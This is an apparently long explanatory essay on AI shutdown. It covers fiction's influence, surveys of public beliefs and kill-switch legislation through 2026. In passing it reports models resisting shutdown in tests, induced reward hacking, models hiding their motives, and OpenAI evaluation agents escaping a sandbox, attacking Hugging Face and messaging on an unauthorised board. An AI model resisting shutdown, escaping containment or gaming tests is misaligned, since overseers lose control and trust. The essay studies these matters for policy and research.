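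In 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers about risks from advanced AI, and put to them the argument that a capable system would have reasons to avoid being shut down. They disagreed about whether it was sound. Some who rejected it replied that nobody would design a system that way, or that people would supervise it. These replies resemble Samuel's, and they came from people who build systems that learn. The interviews were not designed to find out whether anyone's reaction came from *2001* or from years of restarting crashed programs.

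Fiction also gives engineers a reason to dismiss the subject. Sienicki and Sienicki respond to the objection that AI extinction scenarios are science fiction. They concede that some accounts are more detailed than the evidence justifies, but argue that the mechanisms, such as the way a local failure spreads through connected systems, deserve separate study. A researcher who associates shutdown problems with Skynet might take them less seriously, and a count of favourite books would not show this influence of fiction.

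### Stories as training data

Since about 2025, developers have also had a technical reason to care about fiction. The text that language models learn from includes stories in which HAL pleads for its life and Skynet strikes first. A model that reads that its operators plan to disconnect it might resist, as the machines in those stories do. If so, fiction would affect how models respond to shutdown, even if it didn't change what anyone believes.

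Several experiments show that training a model on descriptions of AI can change its behaviour. In 2025, Nathan Hu and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on invented documents about Claude's supposed tendency to "reward hack", or game the scoring of a task instead of doing it properly. The documents contained no demonstrations of reward hacking, but the models did more of it afterwards. Further training of the kind used for real products removed the most serious cases.

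In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Cameron Tice, Puria Radmard and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, varying how much text about AI each one learned from. Extra documents about misaligned AI made a model give more misaligned answers, while extra documents about AI behaving well reduced its misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

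Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tried to use the same effect. *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026) reports their experiments on older Claude models that had misbehaved in a test of fictional dilemmas. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour in the test to about zero. Stories of AIs behaving well also helped, as did documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Models may therefore learn something more general from good stories than from correct answers, although stories were one of several materials that worked.

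Other causes may be enough to explain shutdown resistance without blaming rogue-AI stories. The models in Palisade's tests had probably all learned from much the same books and websites, yet some interfered with shutdown constantly and others hardly at all. Differences in later training explain this more easily than differences in reading. The effect of adding a single sentence about priorities also suggests that many models were confused about their instructions rather than imitating fictional AIs. Omohundro's argument also applies to machines that have never read a story.

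The experiments also defined stories broadly. The documents in the studies by Hu and Tice were mostly synthetic and written to make a point about AI, and ordinary text about misaligned AI includes news reports, forum arguments and technical papers as well as novels. *The Off-Switch Game* itself describes a robot disabling its switch. Fiction is also more varied than the worry suggests. A model that has learned about Skynet has probably also learned about the Terminator that asked to be destroyed. No known study has isolated the effect of fiction. Researchers would have to train otherwise identical models with and without the novels and scripts, keep the technical papers in both, and then give them the same shutdown test.

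## What the public expects, and whether fiction taught it

To study whether fiction shaped what the public believes about stopping an AI, researchers have to start from those beliefs and look for signs of where they came from. They can't raise two groups of people who differ only in whether they have watched *Star Trek*, although they could train one language model on novels and another without them.

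### Why not just shut it off?

In 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit group, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* describes a survey that asked 1,101 Americans whether they agreed with the statement and why. The researchers sorted the comments of the 342 people who disagreed.

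About 30 of them (8.8%) wrote that AI would be under human control. Most of these thought people could control any AI because people program it, while a few relied on regulation. One admitted not fully understanding AI, but didn't see why the computer running a dangerous one "cannot just be shut off". Ten people (2.9%) called the fear science fiction. Other objections were much more common. For example, 36% said other problems, such as climate change, mattered more, and 21.6% said AI was not a threat yet.

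These figures probably understate how many people expect to be able to switch an AI off. Each person wrote only a brief comment, and someone who wrote about climate change might also have mentioned the switch if asked. Rethink Priorities sorted only the comments of people who disagreed, did not weight them to match the population, and warns that people may not know the real reasons for their opinions.

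None of the quoted comments suggests stopping an AI with an argument or a puzzle. They mention programming, regulation, content filters and the lack of a physical body. One person thought AI had no reason to take over because it doesn't experience emotion. Someone who believes this would presumably not expect guilt to work on an AI the way it does on the M-5.

Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, asked 2,519 American adults a more direct question in October 2025. Of these, 41.5% at least somewhat agreed that generative AI systems, which produce text, images or music, "can only do what humans tell them to do". Another 33.3% disagreed, and the rest did neither. The statement is close to what Arthur Samuel told Norbert Wiener in 1960, but some people may have agreed simply because a chatbot usually waits for a message before it does anything.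 The belief also doesn't imply that the system will be easy to stop, since Wiener's bottle factory ruined its owner while doing exactly what he had told it to do.

In the same survey, 65.3% agreed that generative AI should be held responsible for the consequences of its decisions. The two shares add up to 106.8%, so at least 6.8% of respondents agreed with both statements, even though it seems strange to blame a machine that can only follow orders. Many people probably judge each statement separately and have no settled theory of how AI works, so it is risky to infer one belief from another.

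### Wanting a switch and believing in one

In a poll of 1,007 likely American voters on June 10 and 11, 2026, 86% agreed that "There should be a guaranteed 'off switch' for the most powerful AI systems," 6% disagreed and 9% were not sure (AI Policy Institute, *AI Toplines*, 2026). Democrats (88%) and Republicans (83%) agreed at similar rates.

The statement is easy to agree with because it mentions no drawback and few people would object to a guarantee. It also came straight after two statements about losing control of AI, one of which described the risk as "serious". The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) explains that most of the poll's policy questions paired each option with its strongest objection, but the off-switch question did not. Support was 59% for government safety testing, where the question included the critics' case. Safety testing is a different proposal,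 so the gap can't all be attributed to the wording. The institute describes its research as independent, though its report is plainly sympathetic to mandatory safety rules.

*AI Principles* (2026), a February poll of 1,004 likely voters, asked about shutdown in two ways. In the first, 69% strongly agreed and 14% somewhat agreed that powerful AI systems must have mechanisms that let operators promptly shut them down. The statement appeared under the heading "Keeping Humans in Charge", which probably encouraged agreement. The second asked people to choose between two positions. One called for human control, a dependable off-switch and honesty from AI companies, and the other argued that mandatory oversight slows progress and blocks useful systems. People preferred the first position by 77% to 11%. Each position combined several ideas, but the result suggests that support holds when people see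 the opposing argument.

Neither poll measured whether people think such a switch already exists. The 86% of voters who agreed that there should be an off switch could include some who believe AI companies already have one, some who believe they don't, and some who believe they never could. These groups would expect different things in a real emergency.

Voters may not all have been picturing the same switch, and some might have imagined a physical button. The AI Policy Institute notes that its question named no mechanism, and describes three possible kinds of control. Governments could control access to the specialised chips that AI needs, companies could withdraw access to a model or restrict what it can do, and data centre operators could cut the power or the network.

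### Whether people expect resistance

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) comes closer to measuring what people believe. In autumn 2025, the polling firm asked 2,000 American adults whether AI already had each of several abilities, would have it within a certain number of years, or would never have it. They could also say they weren't sure. Just under half correctly judged AI's ability to deceive people, and fewer were correct about its ability to act to prevent its own shutdown.

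The poll does not show that most Americans think AI will always shut down obediently. The pollsters evidently counted "already can" as the correct answer, so the wrong answers included "never" and "not sure" but also the view that AI would be able to prevent a shutdown within two or three years. The wording of the question was also ambiguous. In Palisade's tests, models acted to prevent a shutdown, but staff could have stopped them at any time, so someone who knew about the tests might reasonably have wondered whether "prevent" meant trying or succeeding.

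The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) presents this survey as a "clear mandate for policymakers" to proceed cautiously. The institute has a strong position of its own, having called in 2023 for a pause in training the most powerful models, and it encourages independent researchers to do more such surveys. The survey found that people who know more about AI want tighter safeguards. Among the highest scorers on the list of abilities, 77% thought the risk of AI becoming impossible to control was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 52% of the lowest scorers.

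This may be partly circular. People earned points for saying that AI can already deceive people and resist shutdown, and anyone who believes those things has more reason to worry about control. The pollsters could check by recalculating the scores using only neutral abilities, such as translation and film recommendations, and seeing how much of the gap remained.

All of these surveys predate July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, so public expectations may since have changed.

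### A machine made of rules

In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute, a think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research asked 2,301 American adults how chatbots work, and released the full data. Mishra (2026), in *How do people think AI works?*, analysed the answers. Most people (86%) knew that a chatbot writes and answers questions with text, but far fewer knew how:

| Question | Answer | Share |
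|---|---|---|
| How did the AI learn to write? | It read huge amounts of text (correct) | 39% |
| | Programmers wrote down rules | 33% |
| | People typed in answers to millions of questions | 23% |
| What does it do when it replies? | Looks up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| | Guesses the next words from patterns (correct) | 28% |
| | Follows a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| What is a "hallucination"? | The AI makes something up (correct) | 51% |
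| | It creates images in its mind | 21% |
| | It gets overwhelmed by too many questions | 18% |

Two of the wrong answers together describe a machine that follows rules programmers wrote and breaks down when people ask it too much. This fairly describes Nomad, or the Brain in Dickson's story. A person who saw AI this way might well expect a paradox to jam it.

But the 33% and the 18% may be largely different people, and the published shares are compatible with no one having given both answers. Neither answer implies that a contradiction stops the machine. A program that follows written rules usually stores a contradiction or applies whichever rule comes first, and many people have used enough software to know that programs often keep running after bad input.

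Both wrong answers also have simpler explanations. "Hallucination" is a misleading word for an invented fact, and anyone who hadn't heard it applied to AI had to guess what it meant. An exhausted person may start to hallucinate, so "overwhelmed" is a sensible guess. Websites do fail when too many people use them at once, and ChatGPT used to turn people away with a message that it was at capacity.

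The answer about rules was correct for most of the history of computing. Programmers wrote the patterns that ELIZA used, and they still write the phone menus that banks use. Mishra found that older people were more likely to choose this answer, while the youngest adults were the most likely to choose the correct one. Older people are also more likely to have watched Kirk argue with computers when the episodes were new, so they could have learned the answer from real computers or from fiction. A researcher could separate these explanations by comparing people of the same age who had and hadn't watched the series.

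Using a chatbot does not seem to correct people's misconceptions either. Regular users did no better than everyone else when asked how a chatbot produces its replies, with 27% answering correctly and 44% choosing the database. Replies look much the same to the user whether the system looks them up or generates them.

### The case that fiction misleads

In a 2007 essay, "The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence", Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later helped define corrigibility, made the best-known argument against using stories as a guide to AI. He wrote that when he raised the subject of advanced AI, more than half the time the first thing he heard was a comparison to *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. He complained that people treated a film like a historical event that might happen again, though he did not accuse them of believing it was true.

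He gave two main reasons why this goes wrong. A forecaster can assign probabilities to several outcomes, but a storyteller has to choose one, and chooses it because it makes a good story. Kirk's argument always defeats Nomad in "The Changeling", but that isn't evidence of how often such an argument would work. A story also sets the starting point for a discussion, even for people who reject it. Someone who thinks *The Terminator* is silly may still argue about whether robots will hate us, and never consider cases like the bottle factory, which involve no hatred.

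This is a good argument about what people should conclude from fiction, but its only evidence of what they do conclude is one man's conversations.

In a *New York Times* article, Ed Finn, who directs a centre for science and the imagination at Arizona State University, called the fear of killer robots "a dangerous way to think about A.I." because stories influence policy decisions about how such systems should operate. The political scientists Daniel and Musgrave have suggested that films and novels do this by giving people "synthetic experiences" that affect their later thinking somewhat as real experiences would. If so, a person who had watched Kirk talk several computers to death would have something like a memory of the method working.

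### A thousand Americans and killer robots

Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested whether fiction influences opinion about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person deciding. They summarised the experiment for the political science site Good Authority in reply to Finn. A representative sample of 1,000 Americans answered questions about these weapons and said which popular films and series they had seen from a list that included several with killer robots. Half answered the film questions first, so that science fiction was fresh in their minds. The researchers also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" changed people's answers.

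Neither the reminder nor the name had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose the weapons, especially if they had answered the film questions first. Few people mentioned science fiction when explaining their views in their own words. Young and Carpenter concluded that the public's opposition came mainly from legitimate worries about the weapons themselves.

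The result is evidence against the idea that campaigners can frighten the public simply by mentioning the Terminator. It is weaker evidence against Yudkowsky or Finn, because the experiment changed only whether people had just been thinking about films, not which films they had seen. If nearly everyone had absorbed the same ideas from *The Terminator* years earlier, both halves of the sample would have held them, and a reminder might have had no effect.

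A sample of this size could also miss a small effect. If about 500 people answered the questions in each order and around half opposed the weapons, the experiment would usually have detected a difference of nine percentage points between the groups but missed a difference of three.

The finding about heavy viewers has a different weakness, because people chose for themselves how much science fiction to watch. The films may have made them wary of autonomous weapons, or people who already worry about technology may enjoy films about it going wrong. The stronger reaction after a reminder is better evidence that fiction has an effect, since Young and Carpenter chose at random who got the reminder, but it comes from a small part of the sample.

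### Viewers, news and conversation

In *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) surveyed 1,936 American adults in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again about six months later. The first survey asked people what first came to mind when they thought about AI.

Science fiction came up in 11% of the answers, far below Yudkowsky's "more than half the time". *The Terminator* or its computer, Skynet, appeared in 35 answers, HAL or *2001* in ten, and *Star Trek* in only five. Some people who mentioned fiction were thinking of a friendly machine, such as the android Data from a later *Star Trek* series. So most Americans don't think first of the stories in which talk destroys a computer.

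Fiction's influence could be larger than 11%. The most common single answer, given by 554 people, was some version of "robots", which the researchers counted as a general comment about technology. But the word comes from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), in which artificial workers wipe out the human race, and the answer alone doesn't show whether a person was thinking of factory robots or robots in films.

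The survey also gave people a single text box, and many wrote only a word or a brief phrase. Fiction would have many more chances to come up in a long interview. But people who mention films may be using them only as a shared way to describe what could go wrong, not as instructions for fixing it.

Brewer and colleagues found that watching science fiction did not predict support for AI, or how that support changed over the six months, once they accounted for differences such as sex, education and how closely people followed technology news. They suggest this may be because films and series show friendly machines as well as menacing ones.

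Viewing did matter in combination with other habits. The table gives predicted support for AI in the second survey, on a scale from 0 (strong opposition) to 4 (strong support):

| Other habit | Doesn't watch science fiction | Watches it regularly |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't follow technology news | 2.33 | 2.40 |
| Follows it regularly | 2.30 | 2.89 |
| Doesn't talk about technology | 2.59 | 2.65 |
| Talks about it regularly | 2.48 | 1.77 |

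Fans who followed the news became more favourable to AI, and fans who talked about technology with friends or family became less favourable. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the news, which was mostly positive in 2020, made the menacing films seem exaggerated, and that these films gave people more to talk about than the friendly ones. Both explanations are plausible, but the survey did not record what people said. The three combinations of habits that the researchers tested explained less than one additional percentage point of the variation in attitudes.

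An earlier experiment by Bingaman and others, described by Brewer and colleagues, supports the idea that context matters. It showed people images of AI alongside a short argument. Support was lowest when menacing images, such as Skynet, accompanied an argument that AI could have catastrophic effects, and highest when friendly robots accompanied an argument about social progress. Because the experiment randomly assigned what people saw, it is better evidence that fictional images can affect opinion, at least for a few minutes.

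All of this research is about whether people like AI or fear it, which doesn't tell us whether they think it could be stopped. A person can be afraid of AI and still think that unplugging it would work.

### Plugs, reboots and filters

People have good reasons unrelated to films to believe that AI can be switched off. Almost everybody has restarted a frozen computer or unplugged a router, and it nearly always worked. A chatbot has a button that stops its reply. Even the phrase "AI system" suggests equipment in a building, which would have a power supply.

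One respondent to the Rethink Priorities survey argued more specifically that AI companies can clearly control exactly what their products do, because most have managed to filter out illegal and sexual content. This is a reasonable inference from using a chatbot, but it is mistaken. A filter that blocks most bad replies shows that a company can influence its model, but not that it can control everything the model does, and people regularly get round such filters.

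The belief is also largely true at present, since staff can stop an ordinary chatbot by shutting down the servers that run it. People are mistaken mainly when they apply it to systems that have spread to many computers, that do damage before anyone notices, or that a hospital can't manage without. Restarting devices at home doesn't prepare them for these problems, because a household router isn't spread across many computers and can be restarted without endangering anyone.

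If people had learned about shutdown from films, they would more likely expect a computer to resist it. HAL, Colossus and Skynet all fight back when somebody tries to turn them off, and only the older episodes suggest that the right words can stop a computer. The person who asked why the computer "cannot just be shut off" sounds more like someone thinking about a computer at home.

Fiction might still affect what people expect indirectly. The ten people who dismissed the danger as science fiction associated it with films and discounted it for that reason. One wrote that people fear AI "because of movies and shows". Finn worried that stories make people too afraid of rogue machines, but the same stories may leave others less afraid than they should be, because a real warning now sounds like fiction.

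People who rely on experience with household machines are likely to talk about plugs, servers and restarting. People who learned from the logic-paradox trope are likely to talk about confusing the machine or reasoning with it, and to expect this to work on a computer that has no switch. The few comments available fit the first explanation much better, but the commenters were explaining why they rejected a statement about extinction, and no one had asked them how they would stop an AI.

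### Questions nobody has asked

No known survey or experiment tests the logic-paradox trope. It would take only a few questions to find out how many people believe its claims:

1. If someone gives an AI a statement that contradicts itself, will the AI answer, stop working or do something else?
2. If the AI does stop, will the things it controls be safe?
3. Could one person stop a dangerous AI just by talking to it?

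The answers would still not show where the beliefs came from. To find out, researchers could show one group the M-5's last scene, a second the scene in which Colossus defeats its programmers, and a third a clip with no computers, then ask all three the same questions. They should ask again some weeks later, because people who have just watched a computer destroy itself may repeat what they saw.

Such an experiment would not need to be very large. Suppose that 10% of people would ordinarily say that a contradiction stops an AI, and that the M-5 scene raised this to 15%. Researchers would need about 690 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The total would be about 2,070 people, slightly fewer than Searchlight polled. They would have to recruit more than that, because some people would not return for the second round.

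## Lawmakers and the kill switch, 1983 to 2026

President Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David on June 4, 1983, the day after it opened. The following week, at a White House meeting about nuclear missiles, he described the plot to officials and members of Congress. According to Fred Kaplan's history *Dark Territory* (2016), Reagan then asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like that could really happen.

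In the film, a teenager looking for new video games dials into a military computer and starts a game called Global Thermonuclear War. The computer does not distinguish the game from reality and starts trying to launch real missiles. Nobody can unplug it, because the missile silos would treat its silence as a sign that an attack had destroyed headquarters, and would launch. The teenager instead gets the computer to play noughts and crosses against itself, and every game is a draw. It then tries one plan for nuclear war after another, finds no winner there either, and gives up. This is a gentler version of the logic-paradox trope, since the computer is taught a lesson instead of being given a contradiction and is still running at the end.

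Vessey came back a week later and told Reagan that the problem was much worse than he thought. In September 1984, fifteen months after the question, Reagan signed NSDD-145, a directive on the security of the government's computers and telecommunications. It was meant to keep spies and intruders, like the teenager in the film, out of government systems. It gave the National Security Agency a leading role in that work, which Congress cut back in 1987. The directive did not address how to stop a machine that was out of control.

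The film also deserves only part of the credit for the directive. Its writers had consulted Willis Ware, a RAND Corporation engineer who had warned in 1967 that intruders could get into shared computers, so his warning reached the president through the film 16 years later. The film probably sped up the directive, but officials who already knew about the problem might have written something similar without it.

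### A power cord and a submarine

Barack Obama's best-known comment on stopping an AI was a joke he made in a *Wired* interview in October 2016. When Joi Ito, who directed the MIT Media Lab, mentioned that a few people expected general AI within ten years, Obama replied that "you just have to have somebody close to the power cord", ready to pull it out of the wall. He seemed more worried about narrower systems, such as an algorithm whose only job was to obtain nuclear codes and launch missiles, a scenario close to the plot of *WarGames*.

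In the same interview, Obama said that he had loved *Star Trek* as a child. If watching Kirk taught people to expect that words would stop a computer, Obama would probably have expected it too, but he joked about the plug instead. One joke isn't enough to show what he believed, and he may have been mocking the idea that the answer could be so simple.

In October 2023, Joe Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful AI systems to share their safety test results with the government. The Associated Press reported that he had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. The film's villain is a rogue AI that tricks a submarine into sinking itself. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, watched it with him and said that if Biden had not already been worried about AI, he "saw plenty more to worry about".

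Reed's wording suggests that Biden was already worried about AI before he saw the film. Biden had met the heads of AI companies in May 2023, and the film reached cinemas that July. Reed also described Biden's reaction to real-world fakes, including AI-generated images of himself. No part of the order can be traced to the film, and the order did not require an off switch.

These cases give little support to Ed Finn's complaint that killer-robot stories are a dangerous way to think about AI policy. Reagan's question led to rules against hacking, which was a real problem. Biden's order mostly concerned testing and reporting. A film could still do harm by drawing attention to the wrong danger. To show this, critics would need to find a policy that made sense only because of a film, and none of these is a good example.

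### A legal duty to be able to stop

Lawmakers took up the off switch in 2024, in three different forms. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps run a water supply. People overseeing such a system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure, so that it can "come to a halt in a safe state". The manufacturer therefore has to design a safe halt, which the trope takes for granted. For a water supply, a safe state might mean that the pumps keep running under manual control. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

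At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to set limits on the risks they would accept. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks within those limits. The commitment was voluntary, and it was a promise not to build something, though some news reports called it a kill switch.

California's SB 1047 came closest to the popular idea of a kill switch. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used an enormous amount of computation. Before training one, a developer would have needed the ability to "promptly enact a full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy under the developer's control. Critics such as the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li feared that people would stop building on downloadable models if the original developer had to be able to switch them off. Limiting the requirement to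 copies the developer controlled met much of this objection, but it meant that downloaded copies weren't covered.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected mainly that it singled out models by size and cost, when a smaller model could be just as dangerous, and that it might give the public a false sense of security. SB 53, which California passed a year later, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but not to build a shutdown mechanism.

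Whether California can try again may depend on Congress. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would have barred states from placing new obligations on AI developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. In November 2026, its co-sponsor Lori Trahan proposed letting stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

### Two models go offline

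In June 2026, the American government took two of the most powerful AI models in the world offline without a kill-switch law, when the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let the model find security flaws in software and show how to exploit them. The order barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the department lifted the controls later that month and Anthropic restored the models.

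The shutdown worked quickly, was reversible, and did not need the models' cooperation. But Anthropic obeyed the order, and neither model was trying to avoid being shut down. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, thinks the episode shows the need for a proper law. In an op-ed, he complained that Washington had improvised with a trade rule that had no defined thresholds, and had no option between inaction and "a shutdown felt around the world".

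### The break-in at Hugging Face

The next incident became public in mid-July, when Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, announced that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that the agent had been running on its models, one of them unreleased. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could carry out complicated cyberattacks, and they had escaped from the sandbox, the sealed-off computing environment meant to contain them.

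Semafor reported that the agents attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to the test, but METR later investigated and found that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. METR also found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been exchanging messages on an unauthorised board.

OpenAI was running the evaluation and could end it without the agents' agreement. Recognizing that there was something to stop was harder. Hugging Face could see an intruder but could not shut down another company's models. OpenAI could, but its agents had already left the sandbox and reached another company.

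OpenAI said afterwards that it was adding stronger protections around training and evaluations. The protections may prevent another escape, which would be better than having to stop one.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the break-in. The draft on Lieu's website is dated July 13, so the main provisions were written before the disclosure, although Stan (2026), in *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*, presented the bill as Congress's reply to the break-in. The timing did help the bill get attention.

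The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies to an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Such a company would have to be able to do four things:

1. Stop the system's inference, the calculations that produce its output.
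2. End users' access to it.
3. Suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that look dangerous.
4. Shut the system down.

The Department of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules through its cybersecurity agency, CISA, within 90 days of the bill becoming law. The department would have to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. It would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing the system, disabling one of its abilities, or moving the work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version.

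The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to act after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The order would require a "covered incident", which means any of these:

- The system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
- It conceals an ability, intention or action from whatever monitors it.
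- It escapes control, which includes pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but it would have to obey in the meantime. If the department did not reply within five days, the request would count as denied. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. The company would have to preserve the model's weights, so the model, unlike Nomad, which blows up, could come back once somebody had fixed the problem.

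Ignoring an order could bring a fine of up to $20 million a day. A company that had just reached the revenue threshold would earn about $1.4 million a day from the system, so it would have a strong reason to comply. A company earning $50 billion a year from its system would take in about $137 million a day, about seven times the maximum fine. It might be tempted to pay while its lawyers contested the order, though the government could also take it to court.

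### What the bill would miss

The bill might not have applied to the break-in that made it famous. Broadband Breakfast points out that an incident counts only if it happens outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and that the attack began during a test with an unreleased OpenAI model. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and that an attack on another company is no longer controlled. It would be better to settle this question in the bill's text than in court during an emergency.

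The exclusion sensibly avoids discouraging tests in which researchers, such as those at Palisade, deliberately create situations where a model may resist shutdown. A company that had to report every instance of resistance as an emergency would have a reason to run fewer tests.

The bill may also leave out companies that only publish a model's weights for anyone to download, because it covers companies that offer a system through a hosted service or something similar. A company can shut down its own copies of a downloadable model, but not copies on other people's computers. When Lieu argued in August for passing the bill that year, he pointed to closed-weight models, which he said were already hacking other companies (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

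Timing is also a problem. A company would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, and the secretary could issue an order only after deciding that an incident had occurred. Fifteen days is shorter than the six months that Wiener's factory owner took, but agents can do a great deal of damage in an afternoon. The company could act sooner on its own.

If a system has disabled its off switch, as in the first kind of incident on the list, ordering the company to use that switch won't help. Semafor notes that models have already been caught trying to disable switches, copy themselves elsewhere and hide their motives. The company would need a second way to stop the system, on equipment the AI could not reach. The bill does not explicitly require one, but CISA could add that requirement to its rules.

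The fourth kind seems too broad, because a chatbot that misreads a request is, in a sense, pursuing a goal its operator did not intend. Any order must be proportionate, which should protect companies from the silliest uses of this power but leaves the secretary a lot of discretion. Stan says the "catch" is that the Trump administration would decide.

### September 2026

Kill switches returned to the news in September, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for slower progress, and Jack Clark, one of its founders, suggested mandatory kill switches. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall describes these events, which took about a week.

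On September 16, Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, tried to pass his own bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. The bill would have made developers of advanced AI install a kill switch, but let them, rather than the government, decide whether to use it. Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul proposed a committee to study the subject, but Kennedy rejected the idea as another delay.

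The House bill partly answers Paul's question. Its cost and revenue thresholds would exclude nearly all medical software, so doctors would not need to build a kill switch. But a prescription program might run on a model that the bill covers. If the government shut that model down, the program would stop working too, unless its maker had arranged a backup. Doctors might therefore need a plan for such a shutdown.

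Bill Gates objected for a different reason. He wanted mandatory monitoring, and told NBC News that AI systems could not yet "autonomously grab computers" and resist being shut down. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) reports that he thought the debate showed "how nontechnical various people are". Gates is right that nobody needed a new device to stop the July agents, and monitoring would have helped more. But supporters of the House bill are asking for a guarantee before they need it. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, said in a statement quoted by Roll Call that no law guarantees the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down.

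A third bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, is closer to what Gates wants. Sponsored by the Republican Mike Lawler and the Democrat Josh Gottheimer, it would have the government's standards institute develop ways to identify agents, find out who built them, monitor them and withdraw their access. Such methods would have been useful to Hugging Face, which first had to find out whose agent was attacking it.

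None of these bills had become law by early December. The House bill was in the Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. If Congress doesn't, he and Moran will have to reintroduce it in January. The bill's prospects may be better then, since Democrats will control both chambers and have elected Lieu to their fourth-highest House post. Most voters want a guaranteed off switch, but Kennedy told Fox News that his own party in the Senate had "no appetite" to act (*Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI 'kill switch'*, 2026).

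### Why Britain refused

In early September, members of the House of Lords asked the British government for emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems. They called the power a "vital safety net" (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*). The government refused on September 11. The Cabinet Office replied that the country "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’*).

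American companies make the best-known models and run many of them on computers outside Britain. A British minister could order a data centre in Wales to close, or perhaps have networks block a service, but could not stop a model running in Texas. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) takes its title from the objection that a British switch would do nothing about superintelligent systems built in the United States.

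The power could still be useful despite the refusal. An attack might come from a computer in Britain, or ministers could order a British hospital to disconnect a faulty system it depends on. But disconnecting a foreign service may leave British firms without something they need, and *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports the argument that they should rely less on foreign technology. A switch would be easier to use if these firms had a backup, as with the hospital that Sienicki and Sienicki described.

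### Cables, accounts and chips

The proposals for actually stopping an AI are fairly ordinary. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, told Hall that at a local level a cutoff switch is "technically trivial", because somebody can unplug a cable. Each method leaves something running, though:

| Method | Who can use it | What may keep running |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the power | The data centre's operator | Copies in other data centres |
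| Cut the network | The data centre's operator | The model itself, without outside contact |
| Withdraw access | The AI company | Copies used inside the company, and downloaded copies |
| Stop a keep-alive signal | Whoever sends the signal | Chips made without this feature |

Cutting the power takes more than opening one switch, because data centres have batteries and generators that take over when the mains supply fails. Cutting the network is less drastic. The model can keep calculating, but it can't send messages or give commands to other computers, and engineers can examine it afterwards. Withdrawing access is the most precise method, since a company can close one customer's account and leave the others open. Anthropic had to withdraw access broadly in June only because it couldn't tell which customers were foreign.

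Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, suggested making every data-centre chip depend on a keep-alive signal. Each chip would stop working unless it received a message from the authorities every minute. The Apollo computer's Night Watchman used a similar principle, but it restarted the computer when the program failed to send a signal.

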